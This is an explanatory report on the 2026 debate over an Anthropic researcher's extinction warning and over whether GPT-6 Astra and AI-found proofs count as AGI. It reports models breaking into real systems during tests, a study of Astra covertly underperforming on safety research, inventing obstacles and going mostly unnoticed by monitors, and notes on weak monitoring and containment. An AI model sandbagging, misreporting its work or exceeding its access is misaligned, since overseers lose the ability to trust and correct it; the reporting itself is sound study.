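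Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process".

Even if all three claims are true, they lead only to a superintelligence that nobody controls. For everyone to die, that system would also have to act in ways that kill people, and nobody could stop it in time. Coxon wrote that such systems would be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which describes how they could get the means to kill. He told the Journal he feared that they would refuse commands. But an AI system could refuse commands without killing anybody, and the thread doesn't explain how one would lead to the other. The critic Gary Marcus pointed to this gap two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), writing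 that Coxon had not made his argument explicit. He presumed that it resembled the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

### Dates, probabilities and Hubinger's estimate

Coxon gave dates in the thread and the Journal interview, but no probability. His best-known line, that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", described what the people building AI believe, although he clearly took the danger seriously himself. He told the Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". This refers to losing control by the end of 2027, which could happen well before any deaths.

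Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post, Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to September 2036, a different period from Coxon's "end of the decade." *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) conflates the two periods and describes the estimate as a greater than 10 percent chance of destruction by 2030.

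If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years means a yearly risk of about 1.05 percent, or roughly 1 in 95, because (1 − 0.0105)^10 ≈ 0.9. At this rate, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is about 4.4 percent. Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent, so his estimate implies an average yearly risk above 1.05 percent.

However, he does not think the risk is constant. In a follow-up he wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement". If the risk were zero for three years and then constant for seven, it would have to be about 1.5 percent a year over those seven, and the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be only about 2 percent.

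Other experts have given similar figures. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about people losing control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher than the total. The wording of the question or the mix of respondents must have affected the result.

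| Who | What could happen | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI is out of control | End of 2027 | None given | To Vima |
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None given | Common Dreams |
| Coxon, on television | The human species may be gone | About 2031 | None given | Marcus |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction or something similarly bad | "The next few years" | None given | Axios |
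| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | More than 10% | Axios |
| Hinton | AI causes a catastrophe | No date given | 10–20% | Lichtenberg |
| Typical researcher in 2022 survey | Extinction or something similarly severe | No date given | 5% or 10%, depending on the question | Nolan |

### How far the post spread and how the companies responded

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by Wednesday 9 September, according to Axios, and Forlini put the number above 150 million on Thursday afternoon. PBS News reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views when Marcus copied it.

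Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with that of Jan Leike, whose nearly identical complaint on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" and got about 1 million views in two days. Unlike Coxon, both had worked on safety.

Coxon attributed the difference to timing, since AI models had recently been escaping from their test environments. Lichtenberg added that Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, which left many of them ready to hear bad news about AI. He also described what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's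 audience doesn't show whether his warning is true.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that Anthropic had not responded as a company, and Hall reported on 11 September that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered Scientific American's questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to ChinaTechNews. Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible.

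Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for extreme caution two days before the post, and he, Amodei and Coxon had all signed the July letter. Coxon therefore disagreed with the companies' leaders mainly about whether it was acceptable to keep building, and less about the danger.

### Whether the warning was marketing

Axios reported that critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations, and of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

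Coxon had less to gain than most. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. However, he still owned OpenAI shares, and Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic. Even so, a safety chief who tells future investors that his company has no plan for its most dangerous product is probably not trying to promote the company.

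Marcus accepted that Coxon and his colleagues were sincere, but he argued that their warnings helped the companies anyway. Each time someone says AI will kill everyone, he wrote, investors "toss in billions more", because they assume a technology that could end the world must also be powerful enough to make money. Investors could react this way whether or not the danger is real, so the objection concerns only the warning's effect.

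### Objections from security experts

Many computer-security experts see the hacking incidents as familiar problems that better protection can fix. "The current incidents that we’ve had have generally been security incidents," Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall. Anthropic's cases support his view. In July the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests, after someone had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. Disconnecting them would have prevented the break-ins, whatever the models were trying to do.

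Security teams already know how to isolate a system, limit its passwords and watch its traffic, and they can start immediately, whereas nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. People who concentrate on extinction may neglect harm that they could prevent this year. Dinaburg admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, and he declined to predict the future, but he considered security the more attainable place to start.

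Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, went further. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, blamed the summer's attacks on one narrow type of agent, with four properties:

- It has tools and information made for hacking.
- It runs on a language model whose developers have removed the safeguards.
- Few or no checks limit the actions it can take.
- It works for hours or days without supervision and never gives up.

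Ordinary coding agents do not fit this description. Newport noted that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no high-severity incidents. He thought companies could immediately stop building the dangerous type and lose almost no revenue.

One reply is that a secure test environment deals with only half of the problem, because a model's willingness to exploit a security lapse is also a problem. Anthropic first described its incidents as failures of operations more than of alignment. After finding a fourth incident in September, it emphasised the models' own conduct. The company said that people's mistakes had given the models the opportunity, but that the models had taken it because of their biased reasoning and recklessness.

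Existing defences may also fail against stronger attackers. Companies designed them to stop human hackers, who need sleep and cannot try everything. OpenAI had just used about 10,000 agents on Navier-Stokes. Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, told Hall that 10,000 agents working together would have "the power of the collective" and would eventually find a way in.

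Newport's remedy would have prevented incidents like those of the summer, but it does not cover the route Hubinger fears, in which agents automate the research that leads to stronger models. Those agents need code, computing power and long running times, but not hacking tools. The agents that found the Navier-Stokes proof did not need hacking tools either. A company could give up all the agents Newport considers dangerous and still automate AI research.

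The security experts make a good case for tightening controls first, since this reduces present harm and would give researchers more time if Coxon is right. But their evidence comes from models whose risk Hubinger also calls low, so we can infer little from it about whether the same controls would contain a system much more capable than the people who built them.

### Doubts about the probability

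Hubinger's 10 percent estimate also drew objections. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on 10 percent of the days they gave a 10 percent chance of rain, but Hubinger cannot check his estimate this way. Readers who see a number next to the title "alignment science lead" will still assume that he measured something. Shendruk objected that the figure had no data behind it and gave a wild claim an air of authority.

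In *The contagion of fear*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) was more concerned with how such statements affect people. When he was a first-year student, he and some friends told a room full of humanities students that a virus was spreading through their computers. The students panicked, pulled out cables and ran, and the pranksters could not calm them down. According to Gold, Cantrill considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear as Hubinger did.

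Cantrill and his friends knew that their virus did not exist, whereas Coxon and Hubinger appear to believe what they said. The comparison is still a reason to speak carefully, because sincere people can also cause a panic, but if Coxon and Hubinger are right, staying quiet would be worse.

Gold's objection is harder to answer. The Next Web also stressed that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements, and that some serious researchers put the risk at practically zero. Hubinger had signalled that his view was subjective by writing "I personally think". But an estimate of zero has no track record either. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster has to judge how likely it is, and giving a number at least lets others see that judgement and argue with it.

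The exact probability of extinction also matters less than it seems. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) calculated in October that cutting that probability by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. So even if Hubinger's estimate were 100 times too high, reducing the danger would still be worth a great deal of effort. The argument fails only for someone who thinks the risk is close to zero, or that nothing people do now would change it.

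### Doubts about the route to extinction

Marcus attacked the step Coxon had left out. He thought Coxon, having worked with people at OpenAI and Anthropic, was a good source on what they believe. But he thought a talent for training AI models does not make someone an expert on war or on how human societies survive.

Marcus argued that several things would have to be true for AI to kill everyone. Machines would need a motive to take over, and he saw no current sign of one. They would need to be superintelligent, which they are not yet, though he expects they eventually will be. People would have to fail to switch them off. The machines would then have to find and kill everyone, including people in remote places and those fighting back. He had never seen anyone explain this last part with "nuance and sophistication". He called the Yudkowsky and Soares book the best attempt so far, but found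 its account of the extinction itself weak.

Newport doubted an earlier step. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. Astra's test scores do show this unevenness. But the Navier-Stokes proof, announced the day before he wrote, came from agents of roughly this kind, working on a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. One result in one field does not make these agents superintelligent, but it makes it riskier to assume that they won't become so.

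Gowers used to share the objection about motive. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he argued that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks his arguments from that time are ones people come up with when they first consider the subject, and that the other side has had answers to them for years.

The usual answer is that a system can be dangerous without wanting anything in the human sense. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it will take your queen if that helps it win. Similarly, an AI system pursuing some other goal might take control of computers, money or power stations because they are useful, and resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task. Marks pointed out that recent models had hacked into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". Those models were trying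 to complete a hacking test, so the cases show that a model can take unauthorised actions to complete a task, but not that it plans to take over.

Researchers have also tried to provide the scenarios that Marcus asked for. Gowers describes a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies ways AI could kill everyone and gives examples of each. Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who had feared for the future of mathematics, has since left mathematical research for AI safety. However, a scenario can be possible without being likely, so Marcus could accept every one as possible and still put the total risk near zero.

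Marcus's objection is strongest against the word "all". Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, and humans could permanently lose control of AI without anyone dying. Marks allowed for this when he wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Someone who accepts Marcus's argument about extinction can therefore still fear a catastrophe, and would have much the same reasons to want AI companies to slow down.

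### Evidence from October and November

Coxon's claims about control have held up better since September than his critics might have expected. In August Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

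METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples omitted from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. This fits Hubinger's statement that present models pose little risk and that Anthropic lacks a plan for much stronger ones. If a model is safe mostly because its capabilities are limited, more capable successors will be less safe unless the safeguards improve too.

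On 4 November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that during safety research Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or made up obstacles without telling anyone. OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was safety research and about 16 percent when it was making models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

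This threatens one of the companies' main hopes, which Nolan described as using more powerful AI to work out how to make later AI safe. If the models quietly put less effort into safety than into capabilities, safety will fall further behind. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Its researchers found that the gap in effort grew during reinforcement learning, but they could not identify the exact cause.

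The study is weaker evidence for extinction. Astra's poorer work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. A model that objects to such work may have good values but act on them badly. Its developers still need to know when it is refusing, and in these cases they usually did not.

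Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, from 24 November, supports Coxon's account of what his former colleagues say in private. It reports that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models, far more powerful than the public ones, had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot examine the models, so the report is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are.

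The same report contains some evidence against Coxon's claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A company can evidently slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals, though six weeks is far less than the halt Coxon had in mind.

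Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from people who might misuse the models, but the companies could still use them to do AI research, which worried Coxon most.

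## Whether GPT-6 Astra and the proof amount to AGI

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, but neither gave a standard for judging whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. Standards published by others define AGI in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive to the choice of definition.

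Astra appears to have no published score under three well-known standards: OpenAI's charter, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and a battery of cognitive tests that researchers proposed in 2025. It does have scores on tests of paid work. On the one closest to the charter's wording, it matched a professional on about 21 percent of projects, well short of the "most" in the charter. The Navier-Stokes proof is not evidence that Astra meets the charter's standard, because a different model found it.

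### OpenAI's charter and tests of paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition includes no list of jobs, no method for comparing a model with a worker and no pass mark, so nobody can officially score Astra against it.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition also rests on an unstated value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, a nursery worker's childcare counts because it is paid, while a parent's care of the same child may not. Johnson did not believe Astra was AGI, because she saw no definition or measurement stable enough to support the claim.

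The charter is still precise enough to rule out some systems. An AI model that cannot do most ordinary remote work to a professional standard does not outperform people at most economically valuable work, unless it is far better at everything else.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests this with 240 real projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork, including building plans, advertisements, 3D models and reports. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

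By late October 2026, Scale Labs listed Astra at 20.83 percent, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92 percent. These figures match 50, 51 and 43 projects out of 240, so Astra trailed Opus 5.5 by one project. Astra failed almost four projects in five even though the index counts a tie with people as a success, a weaker standard than the charter's, which requires AI to outperform people.

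The index leaves out physical labour, work that takes months to judge, and jobs that involve talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service. It is unclear whether including this work would raise or lower Astra's score, because language models may do well at tutoring but cannot do physical jobs such as boiler repair. The index also includes many design, video and 3D projects, for which language models have had less training than for writing or programming.

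Poor tools are unlikely to explain the low scores. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the models in its July update had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent under these conditions. The best agent at the test's launch, less than a year earlier, scored 2.5 percent, so scores may not stay low in 2027.

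OpenAI's launch page gave higher figures for other tests of professional work. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, compared with Sol's 53.6. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported that Sol's 53.6 was an average score, and that Sol fully passed only 30.6 percent of the 152 tasks. Astra's 59.3 is probably also an average that includes partly finished tasks, which an employer would still need somebody to check and complete.

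### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, their framework separates depth, meaning how well a system does a task, from breadth, meaning how many kinds of task it can do. A chess program has great depth and almost no breadth. The levels of depth are:

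| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | At least as good as the top 10 percent of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1 percent |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person |

A system counts as Competent AGI if it reaches level 2 on most mental tasks, including learning new skills, though it can be far better at some of them. Physical work does not count. The framework treats autonomy separately, so a very capable system that waits for instructions can still rate highly. The charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition.

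Morris and colleagues did not provide tests for assigning the levels, and nobody appears to have published a rating of Astra. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate. A median professional should match or beat a randomly chosen professional about half of the time. Astra matched or beat the index's freelancers about a fifth of the time, which would put it below Competent for this kind of work. The comparison is a little harsh on Astra, because the freelancers were experienced and their work had already met a professional standard.

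Astra looks much better at learning unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, a player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The test's makers first tried it on about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions successful players needed on each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Someone who gives more weight to games, exams and programming than to freelance design could reasonably rate Astra Competent. On the evidence from paid work, Emerging fits better, though Astra rates much higher in mathematics and hacking.

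The consultancy Forrester announced that Astra was "competent" on a different scale. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* divides the arrival of AGI into four stages, the first of which requires a system to build tools, learn and collaborate. Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3, which Forrester took as clear evidence of tool-building. Forrester judged that Astra only just passed on learning, because what the model learns "dies with the run", and called collaboration "the thin leg".

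Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, so it did not design them around Astra. However, its first stage only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Under most other definitions, such a system would be narrow rather than general.

### A battery of cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, defines AGI by comparison with a person instead of a workforce, as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tests of those abilities are adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests correlate.

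The battery covers ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory, mathematics and perception. Each counts for up to 10 percent of the total score, and 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The models did well on tasks where knowledge helps and badly at storing new long-term memories.

No one appears to have published a score for Astra, or for any other model after GPT-5, by early December 2026. The equal weights still limit what such a model could score. Mathematics is worth 10 points, so a model that could prove every theorem would gain no more than one that had just reached full marks. A model that stored no lasting memories could not score above 90 percent. Forrester's remark that Astra's learning ends with each run suggests that memory is still a weakness. Astra's notes in Codex help it remember a long job, but a worker who forgot everything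 each evening except what was in their notes would struggle in most occupations.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates this approach highly, partly because psychological theory fixes the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can narrow the list to suit a system's results without openly revising it. The paper criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for leaving it unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify. The battery also leaves out autonomy, so a model could score 100 percent and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

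Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, rejected Huang's announcement, saying Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester complained that Marcus himself now relied on ten stricter requirements from a bet, some of which sounded more like superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of Marcus's consistency, but Huang's claim still lacked a score.

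Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His standard was AI that matches all human mental abilities. He said there would probably never be a single test for that, and that ARC-AGI-3 measured only the ability to adapt to something new.

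The ARC Prize Foundation, which is behind ARC-AGI-3, agrees with him about the test. The foundation's Greg Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance", but the foundation declined to call it AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. The foundation also expects a future AGI to solve the games with the test's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself. Astra got its near-perfect score using OpenAI's own memory features instead.

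### From a hard theorem to general intelligence

Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes proof, a far more impressive result than any of these scores. Quanta Magazine said that if the proof survived further scrutiny, it would be the most important yet to come from an AI model "by a significant margin". But OpenAI found the proof with a stronger, unreleased model and used Astra only for the Lean check. The proof therefore cannot show that Astra is AGI, and any evidence of AGI it provides is about the unreleased model.

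The case for calling GPT-6 Astra AGI starts with the fact that it was not built specifically to solve fluid equations. OpenAI reported unprecedented results across its benchmarks, "including mathematics", and the model's agents read papers, ran code and exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier-Stokes problem. The problem had been open since the 1930s despite researchers' interest in it. Terence Tao described the Millennium problems to the New York Times as "lighthouses" that attract researchers' efforts, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine quoted. Very few people alive could have written the proof, and the argument goes that a system that can do such work must be able to do most of what everyone else does.

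That last step works fairly well for people. Someone who can prove theorems about fluids can almost certainly read a contract, follow directions and learn a new card game. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern with a single quantity, g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this research.

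There is direct evidence that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index did not fail more often on projects that had taken professionals longer, and that their success rate was flat or slightly higher. Agents could finish some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game. If so, solving a problem that took people 90 years is also a poor guide to what else the AI can do.

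OpenAI could strengthen the case by publishing the internal model's scores on ordinary work, but it released none with the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, made a similar complaint about the larger set of results that OpenAI published in October. He wrote that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". He could not tell which, because OpenAI had not described the procedure, the training or the failure rate.

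The September results give at least a partial failure rate, since OpenAI set agents to work on all six open Millennium problems and they solved one. The agents used more than half of the 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier-Stokes. The count is a slightly unfair measure of the model, because staff took agents off the other problems once Navier-Stokes looked promising.

### Four objections to the proof as evidence

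Pure mathematics may be easier for AI than other hard work. Kruer (2026) argued in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that a theorem already specifies the job exactly. Mathematicians had examined the Navier-Stokes problem for decades, and Lean is designed to reject false proofs. Most jobs have nothing similar. A client who wants a trustworthy-looking advertisement, for example, cannot write down a rule that separates good ones from bad ones, and an agent trained on a crude rule may learn to satisfy it without doing what the client wanted (reward hacking).

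One reply is that checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Mathematicians could have recognised a correct proof at any time in those 90 years, but they had not found one. In OpenAI's chronology, the Lean work also came after the agents had reached their solution, so Lean does not appear to have guided them step by step. OpenAI did not say whether the agents used it earlier on parts of the argument. If AI needs exact checking, people could write exact specifications for more kinds of work.

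Kruer thinks this would often take more effort than doing the work. He reported that a typical processor project has about three people specifying and testing the design for every person designing it. In many projects, people also discover what they want only while building it, so they cannot write the specification first.

Test scores support Kruer on the main point. Scale Labs lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 99.1 percent on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which uses automatic tests to check agents' work on real software projects. The same model scored 17.9 percent on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but an 81-point gap is hard to explain if the model is equally capable at both kinds of work.

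The size of the search is a weaker objection. About 10,000 agents worked at once, and Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, but a search of that size was not bound to find a proof. Even if each of the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier-Stokes had been a complete attempt, and each step of a proof had offered only two choices, the agents could have tried every possible proof of only about 37 steps, because 2^37 is roughly 137 billion. OpenAI's paper runs to 166 pages, so the agents must have been very good at guessing which ideas were worth pursuing.

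The scale of the effort matters more under some definitions than others. An employer applying the charter would care about the result and its cost, and could treat 10,000 agents as one system. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a single adult, and the ARC Prize Foundation requires human efficiency. If a research community needed the equivalent of decades of continuous work to prove a theorem, the proof would not show that any one member was a genius.

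People also made several of the important decisions, from choosing the problems to redirecting the agents as results came in. Deciding what to work on and when to change course is a large part of research, so this is a valid objection under the charter, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. It is a weaker objection to calling the system generally intelligent, because human scientists get this kind of help from supervisors and colleagues and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

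The model deserves less credit if news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work led OpenAI to concentrate on the version of the problem with an outside force, as Buckmaster alleges in Scientific American, because people would then have supplied one of the most valuable hints. Otherwise, the agents found out for themselves which version they could solve.

The last objection is that OpenAI's proof is not original because it extends a strategy that mathematicians in Madrid had published. The agents still had to make the force perfectly smooth, which the published Navier-Stokes work had not done. Human proofs also build on earlier work. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture with a method that Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing, and Perelman's proof was still a great achievement.

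A better version of this objection is that the strategy works only with an outside force, a case most specialists had ignored. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". Most experts had tried and failed to solve the version without a force, which remains open. So "experts failed for 90 years" overstates how hard people had tried to prove what OpenAI proved. The objection does not apply to the agents' Euler result, because it needs no force and specialists had been looking for such a blow-up for years.

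Mathematicians also explain why a theorem is true, so that others can use the idea elsewhere. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. That judgement may have been premature, because others have since used the theorem and worked through its construction. But a system that leaves people to extract the ideas from its proof has not yet replaced a good mathematician.

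### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Two results in November made it much harder to dismiss the Navier-Stokes proof as luck. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own computer checks and confirmed both versions, along with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

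Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns how many steps a calculation needs. For a square grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that computers routinely use. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Lance Fortnow, who studies such problems, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

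These proofs answer the complaint about the loophole, because the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and has no neglected easy version that would count as a solution. The results also came from two competing companies and from different parts of mathematics: fluid equations, prime numbers and the theory of computation. By the end of November, people could no longer plausibly suspect, as they could in September, that OpenAI had happened to choose the one great problem AI could solve.

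The other objections held up better. Alpöge said he guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By then Claude was clearly doing more than following instructions, but an expert had chosen the direction. Lean could also check every one of these results. They are overwhelming evidence that AI can do research mathematics at the highest level, but they don't show how well it does when a computer can't check the answer.

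### Forecasting and ordinary work

Forecasting is a better test of generality. A forecaster has to judge how likely an event is from incomplete and often contradictory evidence, without the help of a proof checker. No AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, until September, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

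The result was closer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026), which compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

These results count against Marcus's suggestion that the new systems might have no abilities outside mathematics, though the bots were not the model behind OpenAI's proofs. They count less against Kruer, because although forecasting has no proof checker, every question eventually gets a definite answer. Developers can therefore score a system on thousands of past questions and improve it.

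Ordinary work often has neither, and AI fails there in ways that a competent employee would not. One client on the Remote Labor Index wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude, untextured 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not rendered from it. Another client wanted to see an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety thought the setting still looked unprofessional. Scale Labs analysed the failures of earlier agents and found poor quality in 45.6 percent and incomplete work in 35.7 percent.

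AI is not yet good at spotting such failures either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but passed far too many of the newest models' projects. It would have had to open the 3D file to catch the false bathroom picture.

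Astra probably no longer makes some of these mistakes, since its automation rate is more than three times GPT-5.5's. But it still needs supervision, as an employee would if she often failed to notice gaps in her instructions. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices that it lacks information and asks a useful question, Scale Labs lists Astra at 65.3 percent and Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7 percent.

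Kruer added evidence from the job market. Software companies were still hiring engineers who would score far below the models on the usual benchmarks. This does not prove that the models could not replace those engineers, because companies change slowly. But programming is the work AI does best, and employers who could save money by replacing engineers with AI would have a strong incentive to do so quickly.

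## The proof as an argument for governing AI

Hasan's *The Millennium Prize proof shows why AI governance can't wait* (2026) treats the Navier-Stokes proof as a reason to regulate AI. The Jakarta Post put the opinion article online on 28 September, twenty days after OpenAI announced the proof, but the article is dated 29 September.

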